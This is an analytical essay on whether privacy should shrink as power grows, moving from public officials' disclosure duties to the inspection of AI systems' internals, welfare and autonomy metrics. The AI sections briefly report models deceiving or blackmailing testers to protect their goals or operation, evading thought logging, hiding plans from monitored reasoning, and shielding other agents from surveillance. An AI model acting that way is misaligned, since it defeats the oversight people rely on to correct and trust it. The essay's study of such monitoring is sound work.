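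The philosopher Thomas Nagel objects that officials owe an account only of their official acts. In 1991 Anita Hill, a law professor who had worked for Clarence Thomas, told the Senate committee considering his Supreme Court nomination that he had sexually harassed her, which he denied. Nagel thought such behaviour, even if it had happened, was "completely irrelevant to the occupation of a position of public trust". *Up Close and Personal*, a philosophical paper on the private lives of public figures, disagrees, pointing out that people have long used the label "private" to protect men who mistreat women. It cites the historian Pat Thane, who found that the law did not fully stop British husbands from beating their wives until 1978. It also quotes Thompson and his co-author Amy Gutmann, who argued that the public rightly took notice when the head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange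 Commission, the stock market regulator, was accused of beating his wife.

Nagel's principle is sound, but the Hill case is a bad example of it. Thomas was Hill's superior at work, so her accusation concerned his use of authority. Thompson later worried about exposure that did not bear on how officials use authority. *Private Life and Public Office* (Thompson, 2004) says, "The preoccupation with private vice has become a public vice." It argues that the needs of the democratic process should decide what others may publish about an official. On that view, accountability justifies exposing only the facts that help citizens judge how someone uses an office.

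### Why voters may keep secrets

Voters have power too. John Stuart Mill concluded that they should normally vote in the open, because a vote is a trust they exercise on behalf of others, not a right to use as they like. *Mill and the Secret Ballot* (Lever, 2007) examines this argument, which would be hard to answer if power always required openness.

The political theorist Annabelle Lever accepts that power requires accountability. But in *The Democratic Duties of Voters* she denies that voters have any claim to hold each other accountable as voters, even though they have duties to people who can't vote. A minister differs because he has authority over people who lack it, whereas each voter has the same small power as every other. In *Privacy and Democracy*, Lever (2012) uses the secret ballot to argue that citizens' privacy is part of democracy, not merely a means to it.

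Lever (2014), in *Privacy, Democracy and Freedom of Expression*, develops the idea through the case of Oliver Sipple, who deflected a shot at President Ford. Harvey Milk, a gay rights campaigner and friend of Sipple's, told a newspaper columnist that Sipple was gay without asking him first, hoping to help the cause. Lever objects to the power Milk took for himself. Milk made a life-changing decision for a competent adult, with no authority to make it and no way to undo the harm. Among other things, Sipple lost the ability to decide what to tell his family. In Lever's view, even a majority vote could not make a policy of such outings legitimate, because the policy would give some citizens the kind of power over others that an absolute monarch has over subjects.

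Lever's argument supports more privacy for weak people, since they are the least able to hold accountable anyone who exposes them. It doesn't follow that powerful people have none. Lever thinks people who are neither virtuous nor obscure also deserve respect for their privacy, and she allows only narrow exceptions for the powerful. Journalists may publish evidence of bribery, corruption, or a serious illness that could affect a leader's decisions, and they may check whether politicians live by the rules they urge on others.

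Lever applies that last exception to Tony Blair, who as prime minister expressed confidence in a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella while many parents feared it. She thinks it was fair to ask whether his children had received it, but not to investigate, because medical evidence could reassure the public without invading the children's privacy. If he had been vouching for the safety of British beef during the mad cow disease scare, reporters could have tried to learn what his family ate, since eating beef might be the only way to show he meant it.

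A similar distinction applies to Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary, who resigned in 2021 after a newspaper published video of him embracing an aide at work. The embrace was the public's business because he was ignoring his own government's advice to keep a distance from others. Otherwise, his marriage would have been a private matter. Hancock asked for "privacy for my family on this personal matter" (Prindle Institute, 2021).

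### The harm that misuse can do

The most direct argument for requiring more disclosure from more powerful officials is that they can do more harm. A dishonest parking attendant can cheat a few motorists, while a dishonest defence minister can get thousands of soldiers killed. If disclosure helps people prevent misuse of power, it is more valuable when it concerns the minister, even if the minister is no more likely than the attendant to be dishonest. Thompson (2010) makes a related claim in *Constitutional Character*, that officials' sense of responsibility should expand with their powers.

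The weak premise is that knowing about officials' private lives helps the public judge how they will govern. In the 1884 presidential election, James Blaine had profited corruptly from public office but was a model husband, while Grover Cleveland had a clean public record and an illegitimate child. One of Cleveland's supporters proposed electing Cleveland and returning Blaine to the private life that suited him so well. Thompson adds that most of the leading Watergate conspirators led impeccable private lives, and that Franklin Roosevelt was unfaithful to his wife and a great wartime leader. He concludes that a person's character can differ from one part of life to another, so virtue in one predicts little about conduct in the others.

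*Up Close and Personal* replies with an argument from the philosopher Bernard Williams that people carry their dispositions with them, and that rulers who are ruthless in politics often enrich themselves and their friends too. But Williams describes an overlap between two kinds of misconduct in office, from which we can infer little about adultery. Thompson would instead judge leaders by how they treat people who can't hurt them politically, such as unpopular minorities, which voters can usually find in the public record. High stakes therefore increase the value of relevant facts, but they aren't enough to make a fact relevant.

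### Choosing public life

People choose to become ministers knowing that the post brings scrutiny, and someone who accepts a known burden in return for a benefit can't fairly complain about it. In the 2006 British survey that Devine cites, 24% of respondents thought ministers and members of parliament should accept media examination of every part of their private lives because "it comes with the job".

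Knowing about a condition doesn't make it fair, however. If a government required ministers to publish their medical records, a minister would know this when she took the job, but the rule would still need a justification. Lever makes the same point about employment contracts that let a boss dismiss staff for any reason or none, which she considers undemocratic even where voters have approved them. The foreword to Lichtenberg (2012) starts from the premise that a candidate must give up some privacy, and raises the questions of how much and for how long. Consent can't settle either question, and it doesn't cover relatives, such as Hancock's wife and children, who had made no such choice.

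Defenders of the argument can reply that choice matters because it comes with fair warning. An official who knows the rules in advance can sell her shares or stay out of politics, whereas Sipple had no such chance. This is a good reason to publish disclosure rules before people take office and not to change them halfway through a term. It doesn't justify requiring more disclosure from more powerful officials, because an unpaid town councillor chooses her post as freely as a prime minister does.

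### Watching the watchers

The science-fiction writer David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* that new technology would let governments and companies watch people whatever the law said. He feared that privacy laws would mostly stop ordinary people from watching back, so he proposed reciprocal transparency. P2P Foundation's *Transparent Society* gives the example that if police cameras watch us, we should be able to watch police stations. The argument is that gaining information about people gives power over them, and they can restore the balance by gaining information in return, so those who watch most must reveal most.

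Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objected that an equal exchange of information doesn't help when power is already unequal. A police officer who reads your identity card can search databases and open a file on you, while you can do almost nothing with his name. *Deep insights on info age problems* (Brin, 2013) quotes another writer's version of the objection, that the effect of new information is non-linear. A fact is worth more to someone who already has other facts to combine it with and the means to act on them.

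Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008) answered Schneier by arguing that freedom is safest when all citizens know enough to hold one another to account. The police example is weaker if the driver can use other people's power, by taking the officer's name and a recording of the stop to a court or a newspaper, but Schneier is right where neither would act on them.

Their dispute is narrower than it looks, because Schneier also favours forcing governments to be open. He argues that this narrows the gap in power, while forcing ordinary people to be open widens it. This is the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows, and it doesn't depend on consent or voters, so it could apply to a data broker or a secret police force. But it justifies exposing only the surveillance itself, meaning whom the police record, how long they keep the files and who reads them, because learning about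 a police chief's private life, such as his divorce, would not protect citizens from surveillance.

### Better means of self-defence

Powerful people can hire lawyers, call press conferences and frighten off critics, so the same exposure may hurt them less than it would hurt a clerk. They can also hide things that a clerk couldn't. A rule that treats everyone alike therefore protects the powerful more in practice, and the law can correct this by requiring them to disclose more.

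The objection is that a reply can correct a false statement but can't make a revealed secret private again. In 2010 an Australian television channel showed David Campbell, the transport minister of New South Wales, leaving a gay sex club. He resigned the next day, according to *Antisocial media* (Vacaflores, 2022). His office gave him access to every newsroom in the state, but he had no false statement to correct. Power can make a loss of privacy worse, because more people want to read about a powerful person's secrets.

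Powerful people's ability to defend themselves matters more before exposure than afterwards. Lever quotes Paul Dacre, who edited the *Daily Mail*, complaining that even wealthy newspapers hesitate to fight libel suits they ought to win, and that local papers pay to settle. A minister with money in offshore companies has a similar advantage over a reporter. This supports compulsory declarations of things that powerful people can easily conceal, such as property, but it doesn't show that the minister has a weaker claim to keep his sexuality private.

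### Devine's case for leaders' privacy

John William Devine argues that the public has an interest in its leaders' privacy, because leaders mainly make decisions that no rule can settle, and citizens depend on their judgement. He thinks the debate has overlooked this interest, since most writers weigh only a politician's personal interest in privacy against the public's interest in knowing.

Exposure can damage that judgement before anyone takes office. Capable people in their forties have usually done something embarrassing, and they may decide that a political career isn't worth the publicity for themselves and their families. The deterrent is stronger for women, because people judge them more harshly over sex and childcare. The prospect of exposure also affects people who plan early to enter politics, as many prime ministers did. They have a reason to live cautiously and avoid unpopular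 opinions and interesting things they might fail at, so they learn less about the lives of the people they will govern.

Leaders need friends who will tell them when power has made them arrogant, and people form close friendships partly by choosing whom to confide in. Leaders also need somewhere to test half-formed ideas. If every idea may become public, they have a reason to stick to safe ones. They also need to admit mistakes to themselves. A minister who expects her diary or her conversations with colleagues to leak has a reason to blame others or bad luck, and may come to believe her own excuses.

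Devine concludes that politicians should gain privacy protection when they enter politics, not lose it. More depends on a leader's judgement as her office becomes more powerful, so the public's interest in protecting that judgement may grow. He accepts that stronger reasons could outweigh this argument, and he doesn't say exactly where the limits should lie. He also says the argument doesn't depend on evidence of how politicians behave, because it concerns the incentives they face.

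He then considers four arguments for exposure. The first is that good leaders must be good people, and he answers that private virtue is no more part of a politician's job than of anyone else's. The second is that officials are role models, and he answers that setting an example may be admirable without being a duty. The third is that private conduct predicts public conduct, and he answers that history is full of leaders with private vices and public virtues. The fourth is that voters need to detect hypocrisy, and he answers that a hypocrite may still govern well.

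Devine takes more seriously an argument from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, which doesn't depend on any of the four claims. Voters may reasonably disagree about what makes a good leader, and in a democracy each voter chooses her own criteria. On this view, the right to vote carries a right to the information a voter thinks she needs, unless her criterion is morally inappropriate, such as a candidate's sexual orientation. Devine therefore sees a dilemma, because the more voters learn about leaders' private lives in order to choose people of good judgement, the harder it becomes for those leaders to exercise that judgement. He leaves the dilemma unresolved, since the answer may depend on a country's political culture, and suggests that leaders might even have a duty not to volunteer details of their private lives.

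### How far the argument reaches

Devine's claim about incentives can show that exposure has a downside, but not how large it is. Pay, status and the chance to change things also attract people to high office, and these attractions usually grow with rank. The Indian evidence suggests that asset declarations mainly put off people with something to hide, but it covers only financial disclosure. Nobody has measured whether exposure of health or family life drives away candidates with better judgement.

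The harms Devine describes come from losing control over friendships, unfinished thoughts and admissions of failure. Publishing a list of company shares does little to reduce that control, since a minister can declare her holdings and still confide in a friend. His argument is therefore a strong objection to reporters following politicians' children, but a weak one to financial disclosure requirements such as the US government's Form 278e.

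Feminists have pointed out that privacy can also hide misuse of power. Leaders need privacy to think and to recover from work, but neither need justifies hiding how they treat their staff. Devine also cites the philosophers Rob Lawlor and Kevin Macnish, who argue that constant media surveillance would expose politicians to blackmail by journalists and editors. Blackmail complicates Devine's conclusion, because a secret is only useful to a blackmailer until it becomes public. An official with large undeclared debts is more vulnerable to blackmail than one who has declared them. Intimate secrets are different, since publishing them to prevent blackmail would inflict the harm that the blackmailer threatens.

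If correct, Schauer's argument would justify forcing candidates to disclose almost anything, because someone thinks even a candidate's diet or prayers reveal her fitness for office. But voters can use such criteria without having a right to make anyone supply the facts. A voter may ask a candidate about her marriage, the candidate may decline to answer, and the voter may hold the refusal against her. Compulsory disclosure forces the candidate to answer, which requires a reason that other citizens can accept.

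### Weighing one item at a time

The inequality below is this report's own illustration, not a formula from Thompson, Lever or Devine. An item of information should be disclosed to an audience when

S × R > C

S is the stakes of the office, meaning the harm its holder could do by misusing it. R is relevance, meaning how much the audience learns about misuse from the item. It runs from 0 to 1 and can be read as the share of the harm that the audience could prevent by knowing the item. C is the total harm that disclosure does to the person, the family and the quality of government.

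In an invented example, a transport minister awards road contracts, and the stakes of his office are 1,000 points. His shares in construction companies could explain a corrupt contract, and rivals, auditors and reporters can compare them with his decisions, so their relevance is set at 0.05. Multiplying the two gives disclosure a benefit of 50 points. If disclosure harms him by 8 points, his family by 4, and the country by 3 because a few good candidates will refuse the job, the total harm is 15, so he should disclose the shares. The benefit doesn't depend on his being corrupt. When Charles Wilson, the head of General Motors, was nominated as US secretary of defence, he tried to keep his shares in the company. He told senators that he thought what was good for the country was good for General Motors, and vice versa, but they made him sell. He may have been sincere, which is why outsiders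 needed to know about the shares.

Now suppose the minister's marriage is unhappy. Voters would learn almost nothing about road contracts from knowing this, so set its relevance at 0.002, which makes the benefit of publicity 2 points. The harm would be 15 points to him, 20 to his family and 10 to the quality of government, mostly through distraction and the loss of the support that Devine describes. The total harm is 45 points, so the state of the marriage should stay private. If his wife owned a road-building company, that would be relevant, and he could declare it without disclosing whether the marriage is happy.

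An item with no relevance stays private however powerful the person is, because any stakes multiplied by zero relevance are zero. When relevance is tiny but above zero, the result depends on whether costs rise with power. If the total cost of publicising a bad marriage stayed at 45, publication would be justified for any office with stakes above 22,500. But Devine's argument implies that the cost to government grows, since a distracted prime minister does more damage than a distracted junior minister. If that cost rises in proportion to the stakes, it is 0.01 points for every point of stakes, five times the marriage's relevance. The cost then exceeds the benefit by more as power grows, so no office is powerful enough to justify publication.

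| Item and audience | Stakes | Relevance | Benefit | Cost | Disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's shares, to the public | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 15 | Yes |
| Minister's marriage, to the public | 1,000 | 0.002 | 2 | 45 | No |
| Prime minister's marriage, to the public | 10,000 | 0.002 | 20 | 135 | No |
| Contract officer's shares, to the public | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 12.3 | No |
| Contract officer's shares, to an ethics officer | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 2.3 | Yes |

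For the shares, the harm to government from disclosure rises by only 0.003 points per point of stakes, far below their relevance of 0.05. The benefit of disclosure therefore grows faster than its harm as power rises, and exceeds it once stakes pass about 255. The scaling principle thus holds for a minister's shares but not for the same minister's marriage.

These numbers are guesses, and different guesses would give different answers, but they help locate disagreements. Nagel disagrees with Gutmann and Thompson about relevance. Devine adds a drawback that others had left out. Lever would object to the calculation itself in some cases, because it lets a large public benefit outweigh harm to someone who has done nothing to invite it. Her answer about Blair's children depended partly on whether the public could get the same reassurance in another way, so much of her concern would be met by a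 rule that forbids disclosure whenever a less intrusive method would work nearly as well.

Limiting who sees a disclosure often reduces the harm it does. In the table, disclosing a contract officer's shares to the public fails the test, but disclosing them only to an ethics officer passes, because the harm to him and his family drops from 12 points to 2. The relevance may also drop if the ethics officer is lazy or owes the filer a favour, or rise if she knows his job better than a newspaper reader would. The audience also matters when a minister is having an affair with a lobbyist for a road builder. The official who supervises contracts needs to know at once, so that someone else can take the decision, but the newspapers need to know only if the minister takes it himself.

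## Do these grounds reach AI systems?

If a transport ministry lets an AI system rank the bids for road contracts, the system gains some of the influence that a minister would otherwise have. It has no shares or spouse, so it would have nothing to report on an official's disclosure form. Outsiders would want to know how it ranks the bids, and they may have to examine its internal workings to find out.

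An AI model is a computer program that runs on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on large amounts of text and other data. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can search files, send messages or spend money over many steps without a person approving each one. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. A running model also produces activations, long lists of numbers that change with every word it processes. A system's internals are everything that happens between input and output, including the chain of thought and the activations. Interpretability is the work of explaining these internals in terms people can understand.

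The philosopher David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews several ways of interpreting an AI system's internal states. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a second network to re-express the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet as 34 million units, only about 100 of which were active at a time. Just under half the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. But a list of active concepts doesn't reveal a system's goals. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing a plan to kill people or a rule against it. Chalmers would like a fuller record of what a system takes to be true and what it is aiming at, kept as it runs, which he calls thought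 logging. A model's written reasoning resembles such a log but often misstates why the model answered as it did.

### Is there any privacy to lose?

Logging a person's thoughts without consent would violate their privacy, and no disclosure law attempts it. A president must list his shares but not what he thinks about them. American judges came closest in *Herbert v. Lando*, when they let an army officer question a television producer about his state of mind. The producer could choose his words, but a model has no such control over what an inspector reads in its activations.

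Chalmers thinks few people believe that current AI systems have privacy rights. On the standard view, they aren't conscious and don't matter morally for their own sake. If that is right, inspecting a system doesn't wrong it, and we don't need the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows to justify the inspection. A system that ranks road bids would still need more inspection than one that suggests recipes, but only for the same reason that a motorway bridge needs more inspection than a footbridge. Any reason to limit inspection would come from people's interests, such as protecting users' data or the developer's trade secrets.

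Chalmers also thinks conscious AI systems capable of fully rational reflection may exist one day. They might have moral status like ours, and logging their thoughts could then violate their privacy rights. People would have to weigh that violation against the harm logging prevents, and he expects the right balance to be hard to find.

Work from 2026 mostly keeps to this division between present and future systems. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) judge that today's language models don't meet the leading criteria for being a person, which include reasoning, autonomy, an identity that lasts over time and perhaps consciousness. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, states that the company doesn't know whether Claude has any well-being, but that its experiences matter if it has them. However,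 a being can have well-being without having an interest in privacy. A goldfish, for example, can probably suffer, but as far as anyone can tell it doesn't mind being watched.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain who would plainly mind being watched. The company that built her constantly monitors her behaviour and thoughts, usually without her knowledge. Bradley and Saad include "wrongful surveillance" among ten wrongs the company does her, and compare her to the citizens of a futuristic totalitarian state. They argue that even a 1% chance that she has interests like a human's would oblige the company to justify how it treats her.

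Emma's case is persuasive partly because she is copied from people, who feel shame and want to keep secrets. A language model might have moral status without having either trait. But much of the harm to Emma comes from what the company does when it sees a thought it dislikes, which is to erase her memory and adjust her mind. A system could have reason to fear that even if it felt no embarrassment, so a rule about who may alter a system after reading its internals might protect it better than a rule against reading them.

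MINT Lab, a research group that studies the ethics of AI, reports in its review *AI Welfare* that Long, Sebo and Sims count interpretability itself as surveillance and see a tension between keeping AI safe and treating it well. But inspection can also protect a system, because mistreatment would be hard to detect without it. Bostrom and Shulman point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that somebody could imprison or mistreat a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone noticing, and they suggest something like child protection services.

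### Testing the grounds one by one

If a later AI system did have an interest in keeping its internals private, and a ministry used it to rank bids for road contracts, some of the reasons for making a minister's financial affairs public would also be reasons to inspect the system.

The potential harm from misuse is the ground that applies most easily to AI systems. If the system favours one construction firm, taxpayers lose as much as they would if a corrupt minister did the same. Inspection may be more informative for the system than for the minister, because its activations are part of the process that produces the ranking. A minister's private life reveals little about how he awards contracts.

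Bradley and Saad would object that Emma's creators can't plead self-defence, because they knowingly created the danger she poses. This objection weakens a developer's claim to inspect, but not the taxpayers' claim, since they didn't create the danger. It therefore matters who inspects and for whose benefit.

High stakes also don't justify every kind of inspection. Alexander and Simon propose that courts weigh the rights of an AI person against human safety much as European judges weighed Princess Caroline's privacy against the freedom of the press. Under proportionality, the ministry would first have to ask whether a less intrusive check would be enough. It could submit the same bids twice with the firms' names swapped. If the ranking changed, the ministry would have found the bias without reading the system's internals.

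Alexander and Simon suggest that AI persons promise to report themselves to a monitoring system, which would not be a person, if they detect dangerous goals in themselves. This would have the same weakness as an official's asset declaration, since those with the most to hide have the most reason to leave something out.

Accountability applies only partly to AI systems. The system uses power that citizens gave the ministry, so citizens have a claim to know what influenced the ranking. But being accountable also means taking the blame, and Alexander and Simon note that responsibility requires an identity that persists. A language model runs as billions of short-lived instances, and the one that ranked the bids may have stopped running before anyone complains. The minister who chose the system and the company that built it can still answer for it.

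Looking only at the system's internals could even help the people behind it escape scrutiny. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of 12 open-source projects for AI agents and companions (agents that act as a friend or partner). Some projects blocked certain actions in the program itself, while others relied only on a written instruction to the model, and users couldn't tell the difference from conversation. Feng and colleagues warn that people may come to see something that developers, users and the model produced together as the agent's own decision. An inspector of the road system would therefore also need the ministry's instructions, the default settings and a record of who could overrule a ranking.

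Voluntary acceptance does not extend to AI systems at all, because a model can't refuse training the way a minister can refuse the job. A developer could train a system to agree to inspection, but its agreement would prove little because, as Bradley and Saad point out, the system can't consent in advance to the training that makes it willing to consent. The agreement would also be uninformed if the developer had deceived the system during testing, and later training could reverse it. Bostrom and Shulman likewise doubt that engineered consent protects an AI system.

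The company did have a choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the decision to develop a technology the company considers potentially dangerous as "a calculated bet". A company that knowingly makes such a bet can't call it unfair when the public wants to know how it trains and tests its models. But as with a minister, the fact that the company chose its role doesn't settle how much it must reveal.

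The argument that those who watch others should be open to watching in return applies to both the system and its operator. Miru, one of the companions in the Feng study, stored the model's own impressions of the user, which the user had never confirmed. In most of the projects, forgetting a fact didn't immediately delete it from storage. An AI system may also learn things that nobody told it. Bostrom and Shulman imagine one that builds an accurate model of a person's inner thoughts from public behaviour, and suggest that it might violate privacy "merely by thinking". People therefore have a strong claim to see what a system has recorded or inferred about them, but not to see the rest of its internals, just as the argument about police surveillance doesn't entitle the public to details of a police chief's divorce. When a company can read its system's records, the company gains most of the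 power, so it should have to reveal how it uses them.

The argument that powerful people can better defend themselves also fits AI systems poorly. A model has no lawyer, no press office and no way to keep its developer out, so it is less able to defend itself than a library clerk. But it may be able to hide things. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) cites safety tests, in deliberately constructed scenarios, in which leading models deceived or blackmailed people who threatened their goals or continued operation. Within this argument, officials' power to conceal was the reason for making them declare their property, and the same reason supports inspecting capable AI systems. Chalmers warns that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade thought logging, so inspectors would need several methods.

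The argument that companies owe disclosure because the law creates them doesn't extend to AI models, which engineers make without a state charter. Alexander and Simon distinguish corporate persons, which the state creates and may dissolve, from natural persons, whose status it only recognises. If a legislature let an AI system register as a corporation, the system would owe the same disclosure as other corporations. If it had moral status, its artificial origin shouldn't count against it. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however each came into existence. A child conceived in a laboratory, for example, has as much right to a private diary as any other child. Judges have also argued that companies have no personal life to protect, but whether this applies to AI systems depends on whether they have one.

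### Rights that shrink and claims that grow

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that freedoms such as speech, thought and reproduction need adapting for AI systems whose abilities in those areas far exceed ours. This comes close to the scaling principle. They compare it to campaign finance laws, which may limit what billionaires and corporations spend on political speech. Such laws limit a billionaire because his money could drown out a teacher, not because his opinions are worth less than hers. A system that can write a million persuasive letters an hour could drown out every human correspondent, so the same reason would support limiting its output. This argument supports restricting what powerful systems do, but it supports inspecting them only if nobody can enforce the limit otherwise.

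Freedom of thought protects a minister who merely imagines a crime, because imagining it hurts nobody. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an advanced AI might create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them there, so regulators may need to monitor and restrict harms that occur entirely in its private thought. If such beings are possible, the argument is sound, for the same reason that the privacy of a home doesn't protect a parent who beats a child. But nobody has shown that any AI system can create such beings, and the argument would justify looking for victims, not reading the AI's other thoughts.

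Bostrom and Shulman propose limiting what inspections reveal by using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a private computer, report whether criminal activity was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public, so that everyone could check how it worked. Honest owners and users would lose far less privacy to this inspector than to a human ethics officer, who can't forget on request what he has learned about a colleague's debts.

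When the inspector reports a crime, forgetting what it saw destroys the evidence. Alexander and Simon would give an AI person facing suspension a hearing with the right to know and assess that evidence. The inspector could instead forget everything only if it finds no crime, and otherwise seal the relevant records so that a court could open them.

People would also have to trust that one AI system will report another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent that considers surveillance harmful to other agents may have a motive to shield them from it, although nobody has shown that current models do this. Governments face a similar problem when they appoint ethics officers who sympathise with the people they check.

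But Bostrom and Shulman also argue that an AI with high potential to become superhuman and shape world events may deserve additional moral consideration. Some philosophers give a human baby higher moral status because of what it can become, and a potential superintelligence could become much more. Such systems may also bear special burdens for the public's sake, so we may owe them compensation for the restrictions on them, even if they are misaligned and their goals conflict with ours. Developers could save copies of early systems and compensate them once the danger has passed.

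Compensation is compatible with the scaling principle, since a society can inspect a powerful system more closely and also owe it more, just as it pays ministers better than clerks. Higher moral status is harder to reconcile with the principle, because if status rises with power, each intrusion on a more powerful system is more serious. Inspection would then be justified only if the harm it prevents grows faster than the wrong it does. That is probably true for a system that could injure millions of people, but an inspection of the same system that prevents little harm would become harder to defend.

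*Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on moral status. It argues that if people keep deploying systems that can threaten or bargain, without credible ways to control them, people should limit how they coerce, delete and use those systems, to reduce the risk of conflict. On this view, a system's power is a reason to protect it, because provoking a powerful system is dangerous. But the argument applies only while people lack credible methods of assurance, and inspection is one way to get them. If inspectors could reliably read a system's goals, the case for these protections would be weaker.

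### The users in the log

A minister who declares his property also reveals his wife's, and inspecting an AI system similarly exposes its users. Chalmers compares logging a system's thoughts while somebody is using it to monitoring private conversations or a journal. If a woman asks an agent to help her write to a divorce lawyer, its activations and written reasoning will contain details of her marriage. She has no power over anyone, and unlike a minister's wife, she may never learn that an inspector has read about her.

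Not every inspection exposes users' messages. Chalmers distinguishes what a system is representing at a given moment, which its activations encode, from its standing beliefs and goals, which its weights encode. An inspector who studies the weights, or runs the model on invented conversations, doesn't see anyone's current messages, though the model may have memorised some personal details in training. Inspectors need real records only to find out what the system did on a particular day. Investigators of a suspicious road contract would need the records for that contract, but not those of every citizen who asked the ministry about potholes.

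Adding users increases both the benefit and the harm of reading an AI system's conversations. Suppose, with invented figures, that each user has one conversation with the system and adds 1 point to the stakes. The benefit of reading every conversation is the total stakes multiplied by a relevance of 0.05, and the harm is 0.1 points per user. With a million users, the benefit is 50,000 points and the harm is 100,000, so inspectors shouldn't read everything. With ten million users, both figures are ten times larger and the harm is still twice the benefit, so growth in influence that comes only from added users never justifies reading everyone's conversations.

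Reading a random sample of 1,000 conversations gives a different result. If the sample reveals nearly as much about the system, with a relevance of 0.04, the benefit for a million users is 40,000 points and the harm is only 100. The benefit exceeds the harm once the system has more than 2,500 users. But the sample would probably miss rare faults. If a system misbehaves in one conversation out of 100,000, the sample has only about a 1% chance of including a case, so inspectors would also need complaints or automatic alerts to show them where to look.

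### Many copies of one model

Because the same model serves everyone, inspecting one copy reveals a good deal about all of them, whereas inspecting one minister reveals nothing about the next. A sample can therefore stand for the whole, which makes inspection easier but privacy hard to assign. The model that ranks road bids for a ministry may also answer questions at a public library. If privacy depended on power, the library's copy would keep its internals private and the ministry's copy would not, although their weights are identical.

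Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share rights and responsibilities, much as we hold a person responsible for what he did when he was younger. One workable rule would be to base inspection of the weights on the most powerful job any copy holds, and inspection of activity records on each copy's own job. A copy working in a library would then lose privacy over its design if another copy held a more powerful job, but readers' questions would stay private.

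The copies also make publication riskier. Bostrom and Shulman warn that attackers could experiment on an exact copy of a digital mind to find its weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy. A criminal can't control a minister just by knowing which shares she owns, but with a model's weights he could rehearse an attack on the ministry's system as often as he liked. This is a strong reason to let qualified inspectors see a system's internals and to give the public only their findings.

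### When watching changes the reasoning

Devine worried that leaders who expect exposure will avoid risky ideas and stop admitting mistakes, even to themselves. Something similar could happen to a model through training. If a developer corrects it whenever its written reasoning mentions a forbidden plan, it may learn to carry out the plan without mentioning it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

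In Devine's argument the public loses a leader's good judgement, whereas with a model the inspectors lose their evidence. They can protect some of that evidence by reading the model's reasoning without letting the developer use it for training.

Secret inspection would also preserve the evidence, and Emma's makers chose it because they wanted to know how she behaved when she thought nobody was watching. Secrecy in itself is objectionable only if the system has interests, as Emma does, because it then adds deception to surveillance. Officials at least know the disclosure rules before they take office. It would be fairer to tell the system that inspections happen but not when, as tax authorities do with random audits.

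### People who chose not to look

Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified AI companions for themselves. Some deliberately limited what they could see of their agents' activity. One worked hard to connect her companion to email so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. "These are all part of his own life," she said. Another rarely interfered with her companion's diaries, but when it revealed her occupation in a forum post, she asked it to delete and revise what it had written.

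The study had only ten participants, all women aged 19 to 37 recruited through one social media platform, and nine described their agents as romantic partners. The researchers relied on what the women told them about their systems, and didn't establish whether the first woman later read the letters. Another participant said she knew that AI had no consciousness, although her companion felt to her more like a being with a soul. The women's accounts show how some attached users behave, but they don't show how most people treat AI agents, much less that the agents have any interest of their own.

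Feng and colleagues conclude that users needn't review what an agent writes about itself. But however close the relationship is, the agent's records about the user should stay open to inspection and correction, as should any action that affects outsiders, such as a purchase or a public post. This follows the test of relevance that Warren and Brandeis applied to people, and it doesn't require deciding whether the agent has a private life.

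The interviews also suggest a danger in leaving inspection to users. A companion's influence over a user probably grows with her attachment to it, and attachment made some of these women reluctant to look. Their scrutiny could therefore weaken as the system's power over them increased, the reverse of what the scaling principle requires. The pen pals were affected too, since they were real people receiving letters that no person had necessarily read.

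## Measuring an AI system's autonomy and influence

American ethics law sorts officials mostly by salary, a rough measure of power that is easy to look up. AI systems have no salary or job title, so inspecting the most powerful ones most closely requires another way to rank them. Autonomy is how much a system does without a human directing or approving each step. Influence is how many people and decisions it affects, and how strongly. Capability, unlike either, is what the system could do if someone let it. Lawmakers have mostly relied on a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train the model.

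### Training compute

Training adjusts a model's weights through a very large number of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations (FLOPs). Developers can estimate the total, known as training compute, before they start, so a regulator can tell which models a rule based on compute will cover before anyone can test them. For years, models with more training compute were usually more capable.

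That link weakens as training methods improve. As a hypothetical example, if the compute needed for a given level of ability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 3 × 10²⁶ next year. A legal threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ would cover the model today but miss an equally able one trained next year. Training compute also doesn't measure how a model is used. Two copies of the same model have the same training compute, even if one ranks road bids for a ministry and the other answers questions in a library.

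### Capability tests and time horizons

Tests measure ability directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines a model's results on many tests into one score. But models reach the top scores on older tests, and it is hard to tell what else a model can do in the world when its score rises by ten points.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses ability in human working time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve. If a task takes people t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, the curve has the form

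chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

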